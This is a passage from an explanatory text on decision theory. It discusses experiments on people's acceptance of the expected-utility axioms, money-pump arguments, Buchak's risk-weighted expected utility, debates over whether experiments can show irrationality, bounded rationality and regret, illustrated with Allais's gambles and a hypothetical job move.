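1. People saw six axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves.
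2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked to produce violations.
3. Wherever their gambles conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the two side by side. They could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

A random draw determined which decision counted for money. To check whether people would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, people selected the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites 11%. But people who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as people who had not.

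The table shows how people responded to the conflicts. Some rows do not add up to 100% because a few people changed their gambles but remained inconsistent.

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never choosing a dominated gamble | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
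| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations by people who wanted to follow an axiom were mistaken choices of gamble. This is fairly convincing for transitivity but less so for independence, the axiom Savage thought he had broken by mistake, because people changed their gambles to fit independence in only a third of conflicts.

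An online experiment with 500 people weakens the case further. When people's gambles conflicted with independence, a rule they had selected, they changed the gambles 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When their gambles conflicted with a senseless rule they had selected, the opposite of independence, they changed the gambles 31% of the time and dropped the rule 22% of the time. Their revisions may therefore have had more to do with confusion, or with a habit of following whatever rule they had picked, than with the appeal of independence.

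People with above-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their gambles 27% of the time and dropped the independence axiom 30% of the time. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is hard to interpret, but it doesn't fit the idea that careful thought reliably leads people to Savage's conclusion.

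People who left a conflict unresolved are also hard to interpret. Some may have thought the axiom a good rule with exceptions, but others were probably tired. In a version where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

### Giving people a reason to violate the axiom

Herweg and colleagues thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. Sensible rules may look better than they are when shown next to senseless ones, and people have no reason to reject a rule about coloured circles. Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people revise only if they had selected a rule and then broken it, which left out people who had rejected the rule from the start.

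Herweg and colleagues therefore removed the senseless rules and let all 237 participants in their main analysis, in Bonn, reconsider every choice that could have violated one of four axioms. They also chose gambles that people might have a reason to get "wrong", such as these two:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

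The first gamble dominates the second. Both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. In the last column, though, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and learns that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret may accept slightly worse odds to avoid it. In an earlier experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, with smaller payoffs, 42% of 90 people chose the second gamble.

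Under these conditions people selected the axioms only 61% of the time. They selected the rule against dominated gambles 83% of the time, but branch independence 40% of the time. Branch independence, which people violate in Allais's problem, is the rule that a payoff common to both gambles should not affect the choice.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her gambles to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these definitions were intentional. About half of the participants could themselves be classified. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so by mistake and 52% did so intentionally.

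These figures may exaggerate how deliberate people were. A person would count as an intentional violator if she turned down a rule because she likes making her own choices, broke it without noticing, and then changed nothing. People also had to click a button before they could change anything, so doing nothing was easiest. This method probably overstates intentional violations, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's probably overstates mistakes, but in both studies many people saw the conflict and did not change their choices to fit the axiom.

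### Choosing again without an argument

Another way to avoid pressure is to let people face the same problems repeatedly without mentioning an axiom. In 2006, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker did this with common-ratio choices. People's choices moved towards expected utility when they could both think again and see how their gambles turned out, and moved less when they could only think again. Herweg and colleagues report that, across several experiments of this kind, reconsidering usually makes choices more consistent with expected utility.

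However, people may become more consistent without accepting the reasoning behind independence. As in the experiments on sampling, people who see results may start to give rare events less weight. That could bring their choices closer to expected utility just by offsetting the extra weight they give to rare events when they read the probabilities. In 2009 Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer reported that experience in a market removed some inconsistencies but created new ones.

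Nielsen and Rehbeck also object that if nobody explains the conflict, a person who changes her answer may know no more than she did the first time, so researchers have no particular reason to prefer her second answer to her first.

### Three methods that disagree

Researchers can also look for signs of a poor choice without asking anyone to revise it. Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. They call a choice "improvable" if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently. The term covers more than mistakes, because a person who uses a rough shortcut when the stakes are small may be using her time sensibly and still make an improvable choice.

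They applied the methods to two patterns in choices between gambles, caution over small sums and the common-ratio effect:

| Method | Assumption | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what each option could pay, and how likely each payment is | A choice is unreliable if the person misunderstands the options | Misunderstanding does not cause them |
| Ask how confident the person is | Low confidence means that she suspects she could have chosen better | Choices that lack them are the improvable ones |
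| Look for the same patterns in riskless problems, where one answer is correct | The same pattern has the same cause in both places | Both come from errors |

When people described a gamble problem correctly, they took the certain amount over the gamble 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they made an error, so misunderstanding the options does not explain their caution. When they rated their confidence in a choice below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, they took the safer option 43% of the time, compared with 78% for their other choices, so this method would identify people who take risks as the ones who need help.

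Comparing gambles with riskless problems led to the opposite conclusion. Among people who described the options only after making all their choices, the common-ratio effect was 17 percentage points with gambles and 14 points without risk. These people also favoured the plain amount in both kinds of problem, although choosing it in the riskless problems could only be an error.

Asking about confidence and looking at riskless problems might reveal different kinds of error, or one or both methods might be unreliable. To check the question about confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new people to explain their doubts about the choices they felt least sure of. For half of the choices between gambles, people said that one of their top reasons was the riskiness of the option they had picked. For only 22% did their top reasons include a suspicion that they had decided badly. Someone can be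 sure that she wants to bet on a coin toss but unsure that she will win, and a question about confidence does not separate doubt about the decision from doubt about the outcome.

The match with riskless problems came largely from people who mistook those problems for gambles, so it is weak evidence that caution about real gambles is an error. Checking what people understand is the most reliable of the three methods, but it misses many mistakes. About a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless problems, where people only had to pick the larger of two amounts, came from people who had described both options correctly. The method may miss more with gambles, where people also have to weigh payoffs against chances.

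### Reflection when the options are open

All these experiments used well-defined gambles that stayed the same while people reconsidered, so a researcher could compare the two choices and identify the axiom that the first one broke. Clara's move to Bristol is different, because thinking about it again may change what she is choosing between. If she decides to go, reflects for a week and then decides to stay, she may have noticed an inconsistency in her reasoning. But she may equally have remembered her sister, or thought of asking for a transfer within her own firm. Her first choice may then have been consistent with everything she had in mind at the time.

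Checking her understanding would not settle the matter either, because she could answer every question about salaries and rents correctly and still overlook the option she would like best.

The closest evidence comes from a study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, in which business students recognised many of their own goals only when they saw them on somebody else's list. Prompting can evidently change what people say they care about in an open-ended problem. To find out how often it changes what they do, and whether they are later glad of the change, researchers would need an experiment that follows people through real decisions for months or years.

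## Whether the model or the standard of rationality is at fault

Savage and Allais agreed that expected utility fails to predict many people's choices between Allais's gambles. Savage thought those people, himself included, had made a mistake. Allais thought they were choosing sensibly and that Savage's axioms were too strict.

### Three verdicts

When people's choices conflict with expected utility, we can conclude that the theory describes them badly, that they are irrational, or that the theory is the wrong standard of rationality. Peterson (2009), in *Overview of descriptive decision theory*, says that either people should behave differently or something is wrong with the normative theory. Savage held the first view and Allais the second, and both are compatible with the theory describing people badly. The two views conflict only when they concern the same axiom. Allais denied that rationality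 requires independence, so he could not consistently call people irrational for violating it. He could still call them irrational for violating transitivity or choosing a dominated gamble, because he thought consistency ruled out both.

Decision theory could describe people's choices accurately without those people being rational. Someone who is sure, against all the evidence, that a lottery ticket will win may maximise subjective expected utility by paying 1,000 euros for it.

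Researchers' views about rationality influence how they describe people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Francesco Guala and Chris Starmer, who argue that designers of descriptive theories have tended to keep the principles they consider rational, especially transitivity and dominance. Designers of a purely descriptive theory would have no reason to keep a principle that people regularly violate.

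### Paying for what you already have

The best-known argument that people should obey the axioms is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a new professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs the small loss of pay, but she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean lets her swap A for C, C for B and B for A, at $20 a swap. She ends up with A again, $60 poorer.

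She can avoid this by thinking ahead if she knows about all three swaps. She can foresee that if she swapped C for B, she would then pay to swap B for A, and would end up with A after spending $60. So she stops at C after paying $20. She prefers having C and $20 less to having kept A, so nobody has exploited her.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers, and she knows the whole sequence in advance:

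1. The dean offers to let her keep A and end the meeting for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge and end the meeting.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C at no charge.

If she reached the last offer, she would take C. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so when the dean offered B, she would take it. So at the start she is choosing between B and paying $20 to keep A. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

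Gustafsson is criticizing the preferences that would make the dean pay, so it doesn't matter that no real dean behaves like this. But he assumes that these preferences stay the same throughout, so his argument doesn't apply to someone like Regenwetter's advisor, whose ranking of meeting places changes from day to day but is transitive each day.

Gustafsson also assumes that the person receiving the offers considers only what can still happen at each one. A resolute person would instead decide at the start to refuse everything and keep to that plan. Gustafsson replies that when the dean offered C, she would prefer it to A, and that having made a plan is no reason to turn down something she prefers. Defenders of resolute choice think a plan can be a reason, because people who keep to such plans lose less money. The money-pump argument is therefore only as convincing as the assumption that a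 rational person ignores her earlier plans.

### Caring about the whole gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk as one of four major challenges to expected utility as a standard of rational choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative that keeps transitivity and drops independence. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates it with a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up:

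| How the start-up does | Chance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderately well | 50% | 4 |
| Very well | 29% | 6 |
| Amazingly well | 1% | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01. We can get the same total by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well: 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1. Buchak lets people adjust those chances with a risk function $r$. With outcomes listed from worst to best, and $P_i$ as the chance of getting $x_i$ or better,

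$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$, so that an 80% chance of an improvement counts as 0.64. The start-up is then worth only 3.10 to her, and she takes the stable job. Prospect theory uses the same kind of formula, Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, to describe how people choose, but Buchak claims that choosing this way is rational.

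The formula allows Allais's choices. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2, and let $r(p) = p^2$. A gamble with a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million, is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. The certain million is worth 1, so the agent takes it. In the other pair, the agent prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, to the 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.11² = 0.0121. Both choices reflect a consistent attitude of caring more about how things go if they go badly.

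Suppose the same person has $1 million, and someone is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets. If its number is between 1 and 11, she may swap the million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She would swap, because that chance would be worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, while the million is worth 1. Waiting for the draw therefore amounts to taking Allais's riskier gamble, which is worth 0.9901. She would rather pay $1,000 now to cancel the offer, even though she could keep the whole million by waiting and then refusing to swap.

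In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) describes two replies. The first is that a resolute person would plan to refuse the swap and stick to that plan. The second is that if she can't stick to it, she can't really keep the whole million, so paying may be the best she can do. That explains why she pays, but someone who agrees with Gustafsson will still object to preferences that put her in that position.

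*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that expected utility theory rules out too many reasonable preferences, while Buchak's theory allows people to dislike a coin toss between two options they consider equally good. For example, someone with the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ values an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0 at 1, the same as a certain 1. But she values a coin toss between those two options at only 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. It is hard to see why she should give up anything to avoid the toss.

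Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars is a gamble, because nobody knows how it would affect their life. Buchak (2017) reports their calculation in *Replies to Commentators*. They replaced each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible utilities around 0, 1 or 2. When the standard deviation was 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form $r(p) = p^x$ reproduced Allais's choices. Some did at 0.1, but a spread that narrow means the person is almost certain that the million would improve her life. Buchak replies that the spreads could be lopsided, since a million makes a bad life less likely without ruling it out. She also thinks people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value.

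People may make Allais's choices for reasons that Buchak would not defend. James Joyce suggests that the offer of a guaranteed million makes people feel they already own it, so they exaggerate how bad losing it would be. Buchak cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, in which 14 of 38 people made Allais's choices about health treatments. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons that fitted Joyce's account and three gave a mixture. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even if Buchak is right, the same pair of choices may be rational for one person and a mistake for another.

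### Whether an experiment could show irrationality

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people are fundamentally irrational. He built on Nelson Goodman's view that we justify rules of reasoning by how well they fit the inferences we actually make and accept. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

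1. The evidence for a norm of reasoning consists of people's intuitive judgements about particular cases.
2. The correct norms are the simplest principles that fit most of those judgements.
3. A psychologist who describes people's underlying ability to reason must find the simplest principles that fit the same judgements.
4. The norms and the description of that ability must therefore be the same.

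Cohen accepts that people make errors, but he attributes them to causes such as inattention and poor memory. A tired speaker can garble a sentence and still know the grammar of her language. On this view, if people still favour Allais's answers when nothing interferes with their thinking, the independence axiom is not a norm of rationality.

Stich replies that people may differ in their underlying ability to reason, just as they speak different languages and dialects. Cohen would then have several competing sets of norms. If each person's own principles were right for her, nobody's principles could be stupid. If the majority's principles were right, a common error would count as correct. For example, most people forget that an exceptional result is usually followed by a more ordinary one, and Stich thinks they are reasoning badly.

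Stich proposes to judge people by the principles that experts accept after reflection. This works well in statistics, where experts largely agree about which judgments are errors. The proposal doesn't settle whether people should obey the independence axiom, since Savage and Allais were both experts and disagreed about it.

Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), disputes the inference from norms of reasoning to people's reasoning abilities. When we decide which norms to accept, we can consider scientific findings and philosophical arguments as well as intuitions about cases. The norms we accept may then differ from the principles behind anyone's untrained reasoning. So it remains an empirical question whether people reason as they should.

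Intuitions could still be evidence about norms without determining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a comparison with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging a principle correctly, and their errors are unconnected, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But people's errors may well be connected, as when an optical illusion misleads everyone in the same way. It is also hard to infer people's judgments about a principle from their choices. Allais's choices arguably count against independence, but someone whose choices happen to satisfy it has not necessarily endorsed it.

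### The wrong norm

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that experiments can reveal errors, but that psychologists often judge people by the wrong norm. He argued about this with Kahneman and Tversky in *Psychological Review* in 1996. One of their main examples was Linda, a fictional woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 85% of participants in one test thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That judgment breaks a basic rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

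Gigerenzer objected that statisticians disagree about whether probabilities apply to single cases. On one standard view, a probability is how often something happens in a large group, so the probability that Linda is a bank teller is undefined. He also pointed out that far fewer people make the error when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

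Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already reported in 1983 that asking about numbers of people reduces such errors. They also found that the error persisted when people estimated the number of women in only one of the two groups, as those asked about feminist bank tellers still gave higher figures than those asked about bank tellers.

Another experiment from 1983 avoids Gigerenzer's objection to single cases. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and people could bet on one of several sequences appearing somewhere in 20 rolls. About two-thirds bet on green-red-green-red-red-red instead of red-green-red-red-red, even when they could win real money. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so whenever a bet on the longer one wins, a bet on the shorter one would win too. Those people chose a dominated bet, which is a mistake on any interpretation of probability.

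### Standards for limited minds

Herbert Simon thought it unreasonable to judge people by calculations that nobody could carry out. He distinguished choosing the best option from choosing sensibly given what a person knows and can work out. Resource-rational models can serve as a standard of the second kind. Someone who checks four broadband contracts and misses the cheapest one on the market has done nothing irrational if checking more would have taken more effort than the saving was worth.

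The philosopher David Thorstad has recently defended this approach, most fully in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024). He argues that people with limited minds often have to choose between being accurate and being consistent. For example, a doctor might use one quick rule to estimate a patient's chance of pneumonia and another to estimate the chance of any lung infection. Both rules may be fairly accurate and still occasionally give pneumonia the higher probability, which is impossible because pneumonia is a lung infection. She could check all her estimates against one another, but if she would do more good by examining another patient, it is reasonable for her to tolerate the inconsistency.

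A common objection is that deciding how to decide also takes effort. Suppose thinking a problem through would improve someone's choice by 4 euros on average and take 3 euros' worth of time. She should think it through, but if working out that she should takes another 2 euros' worth of time, she would have done better to guess. She could first ask whether it is worth working out whether to think, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

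The usual answer to the regress is that a strategy can be the best one for a person even if she has never calculated that it is. An observer can then judge her strategy without a regress. This answer is less helpful to someone who wants advice, because at some point she has to rely on a habit or hunch she hasn't examined.

Limited thinking time is a good excuse for a mistake that would lose little money, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem, but a poor one when millions are at stake, because a few more minutes of thought are trivial in comparison.

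### Counting regret as part of the outcome

Someone who wants to keep independence can also defend Allais's choices by describing the outcomes more fully. A person who gives up a certain million and wins nothing may regret it for years, whereas someone who gives up an 11% chance of a million and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

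Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.2. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.12, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.11. Before we count regret, the gamble in the other pair is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.01, slightly more than the certain million. The remaining 1% is the chance of winning nothing and regretting it. If that outcome has a utility below −1, the gamble is worth less than 1 and she takes the certain million. If $5 million has a utility of 2 instead, she takes the certain million only if the outcome with regret is below −9, or more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good.

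This kind of regret explains the choices only if each gamble has its own draw. Suppose instead that a single numbered ticket determines the payoffs of both gambles in a pair. In both pairs, anyone who takes the riskier gamble and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and learns that the safer gamble would have paid a million. The regret is the same in both pairs, so it can't explain why someone would choose the safer gamble in only one of them. Someone who still makes Allais's choices needs another reason, such as Buchak's.

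A more general objection is that redescribing outcomes can make any choice consistent. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who developed a theory of regret in the 1980s, showed that regret can lead to circular preferences. Take three gambles on the roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | €10 | €20 | €30 |
| G | €30 | €10 | €20 |
| H | €20 | €30 | €10 |

Each gamble gives an equal chance of each prize. Suppose a person's regret grows with the square of the amount she misses out on. If she chooses F over G, she risks missing out on €20 on a 1 or 2, which counts as 400. If she chooses G, she risks missing out on €10 on any other number, which counts as 100 for each of the two columns, or 200 in total. So she prefers G to F. By the same reasoning, she prefers F to H and H to G.

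If we may redescribe outcomes without limit, we could make even these preferences consistent by treating "€10 when I could have had €30" as a different outcome from "€10 when I could have had €20". Pettigrew (2015) argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Whether this helps expected utility depends on how freely we may redescribe outcomes.

John Broome's rule limits how finely outcomes can be distinguished, by treating them as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home. Whether his preferences are circular depends on whether it is reasonable to mind being a coward. If it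 is, staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, so his preferences are not circular.

Gustafsson uses a similar rule to protect the money-pump argument. The professor could try to escape the argument by saying that ending up with A and the same bill is worse if she could have kept A for free. Gustafsson thinks a rational person would not care about this difference, so she should not count it.

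Broome's rule keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but the axioms alone can no longer settle whether the choices in Allais's problem are rational. We first have to decide whether the regret is reasonable, so two people who agree about independence and about what someone chose can still disagree about whether she violated the axiom.

### A gamble and a move

These positions differ most clearly over Allais's gambles. Clara's move to Bristol is harder to judge. Suppose she accepts the job after thinking only about her career. Given her own view of life in Bristol, she would have stayed in Leeds if she had also thought about making friends.

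| Position | Someone who makes Allais's choices | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms are correct | She has made a mistake | She weighed what she considered correctly |
| Buchak's theory is correct | She may be rational | The same, but how much risk she should accept is up to her |
| Untrained judgement sets the norms | She is rational if clear-headed people tend to agree with her | She may have had a lapse of memory |
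| Probabilities apply only to large groups | The odds are clear, so this is no excuse | Her move has no probabilities, so she cannot have misjudged them |
| The standard must suit limited minds | She had good reason to think harder about such large sums | She may have stopped thinking too soon |

Many decision theorists would say that expected utility applies only once someone has reduced a problem to a small world, so Clara's choice neither refutes the theory nor shows that she is irrational. This is right about the friends she left out, but the axioms can still apply to preferences she does have. Suppose she can't rank the two jobs, even when her Leeds employer adds a bonus of £100. She might give up Leeds with the bonus for Bristol, then switch back to Leeds without it. She would have lost £100 without swapping a job for one she liked less. Gustafsson points out that nothing forced her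 to go back. He constructs a longer series of offers that would force such a loss, but this requires further assumptions about how she should guard against her own later choices.

Even with a full table, Clara's best choice can depend on whether she uses expected utility or Buchak's theory. When she could move back to Leeds after a bad year, going to Bristol had an expected utility of 51, against 50 for staying. Under Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$, going is worth only 35 + 0.8² × 5 + 0.3² × 40 = 41.8, so she should stay.

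Buchak's theory also makes the problem harder to simplify. If Clara left friends out of the table but averaged over them correctly, the expected utility of going would still be 51, but Buchak's formula would give 45.6 instead of 41.8. Briggs argues that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions, and Buchak accepts that it has some disadvantages. These disadvantages matter most for people like Clara, who can't consider everything.

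Only a standard of rationality designed for limited minds can fault Clara for not thinking about friends. *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) suggests that people often reason badly because they specify a problem incompletely, and that they can recognise what is missing when somebody points it out. If five minutes with a friend would have reminded Clara, she probably should have asked. It is much harder to say how long she should have spent looking for possibilities that nobody she knows would have thought of, because she would need some idea of how likely she was to find one and how much it would matter.
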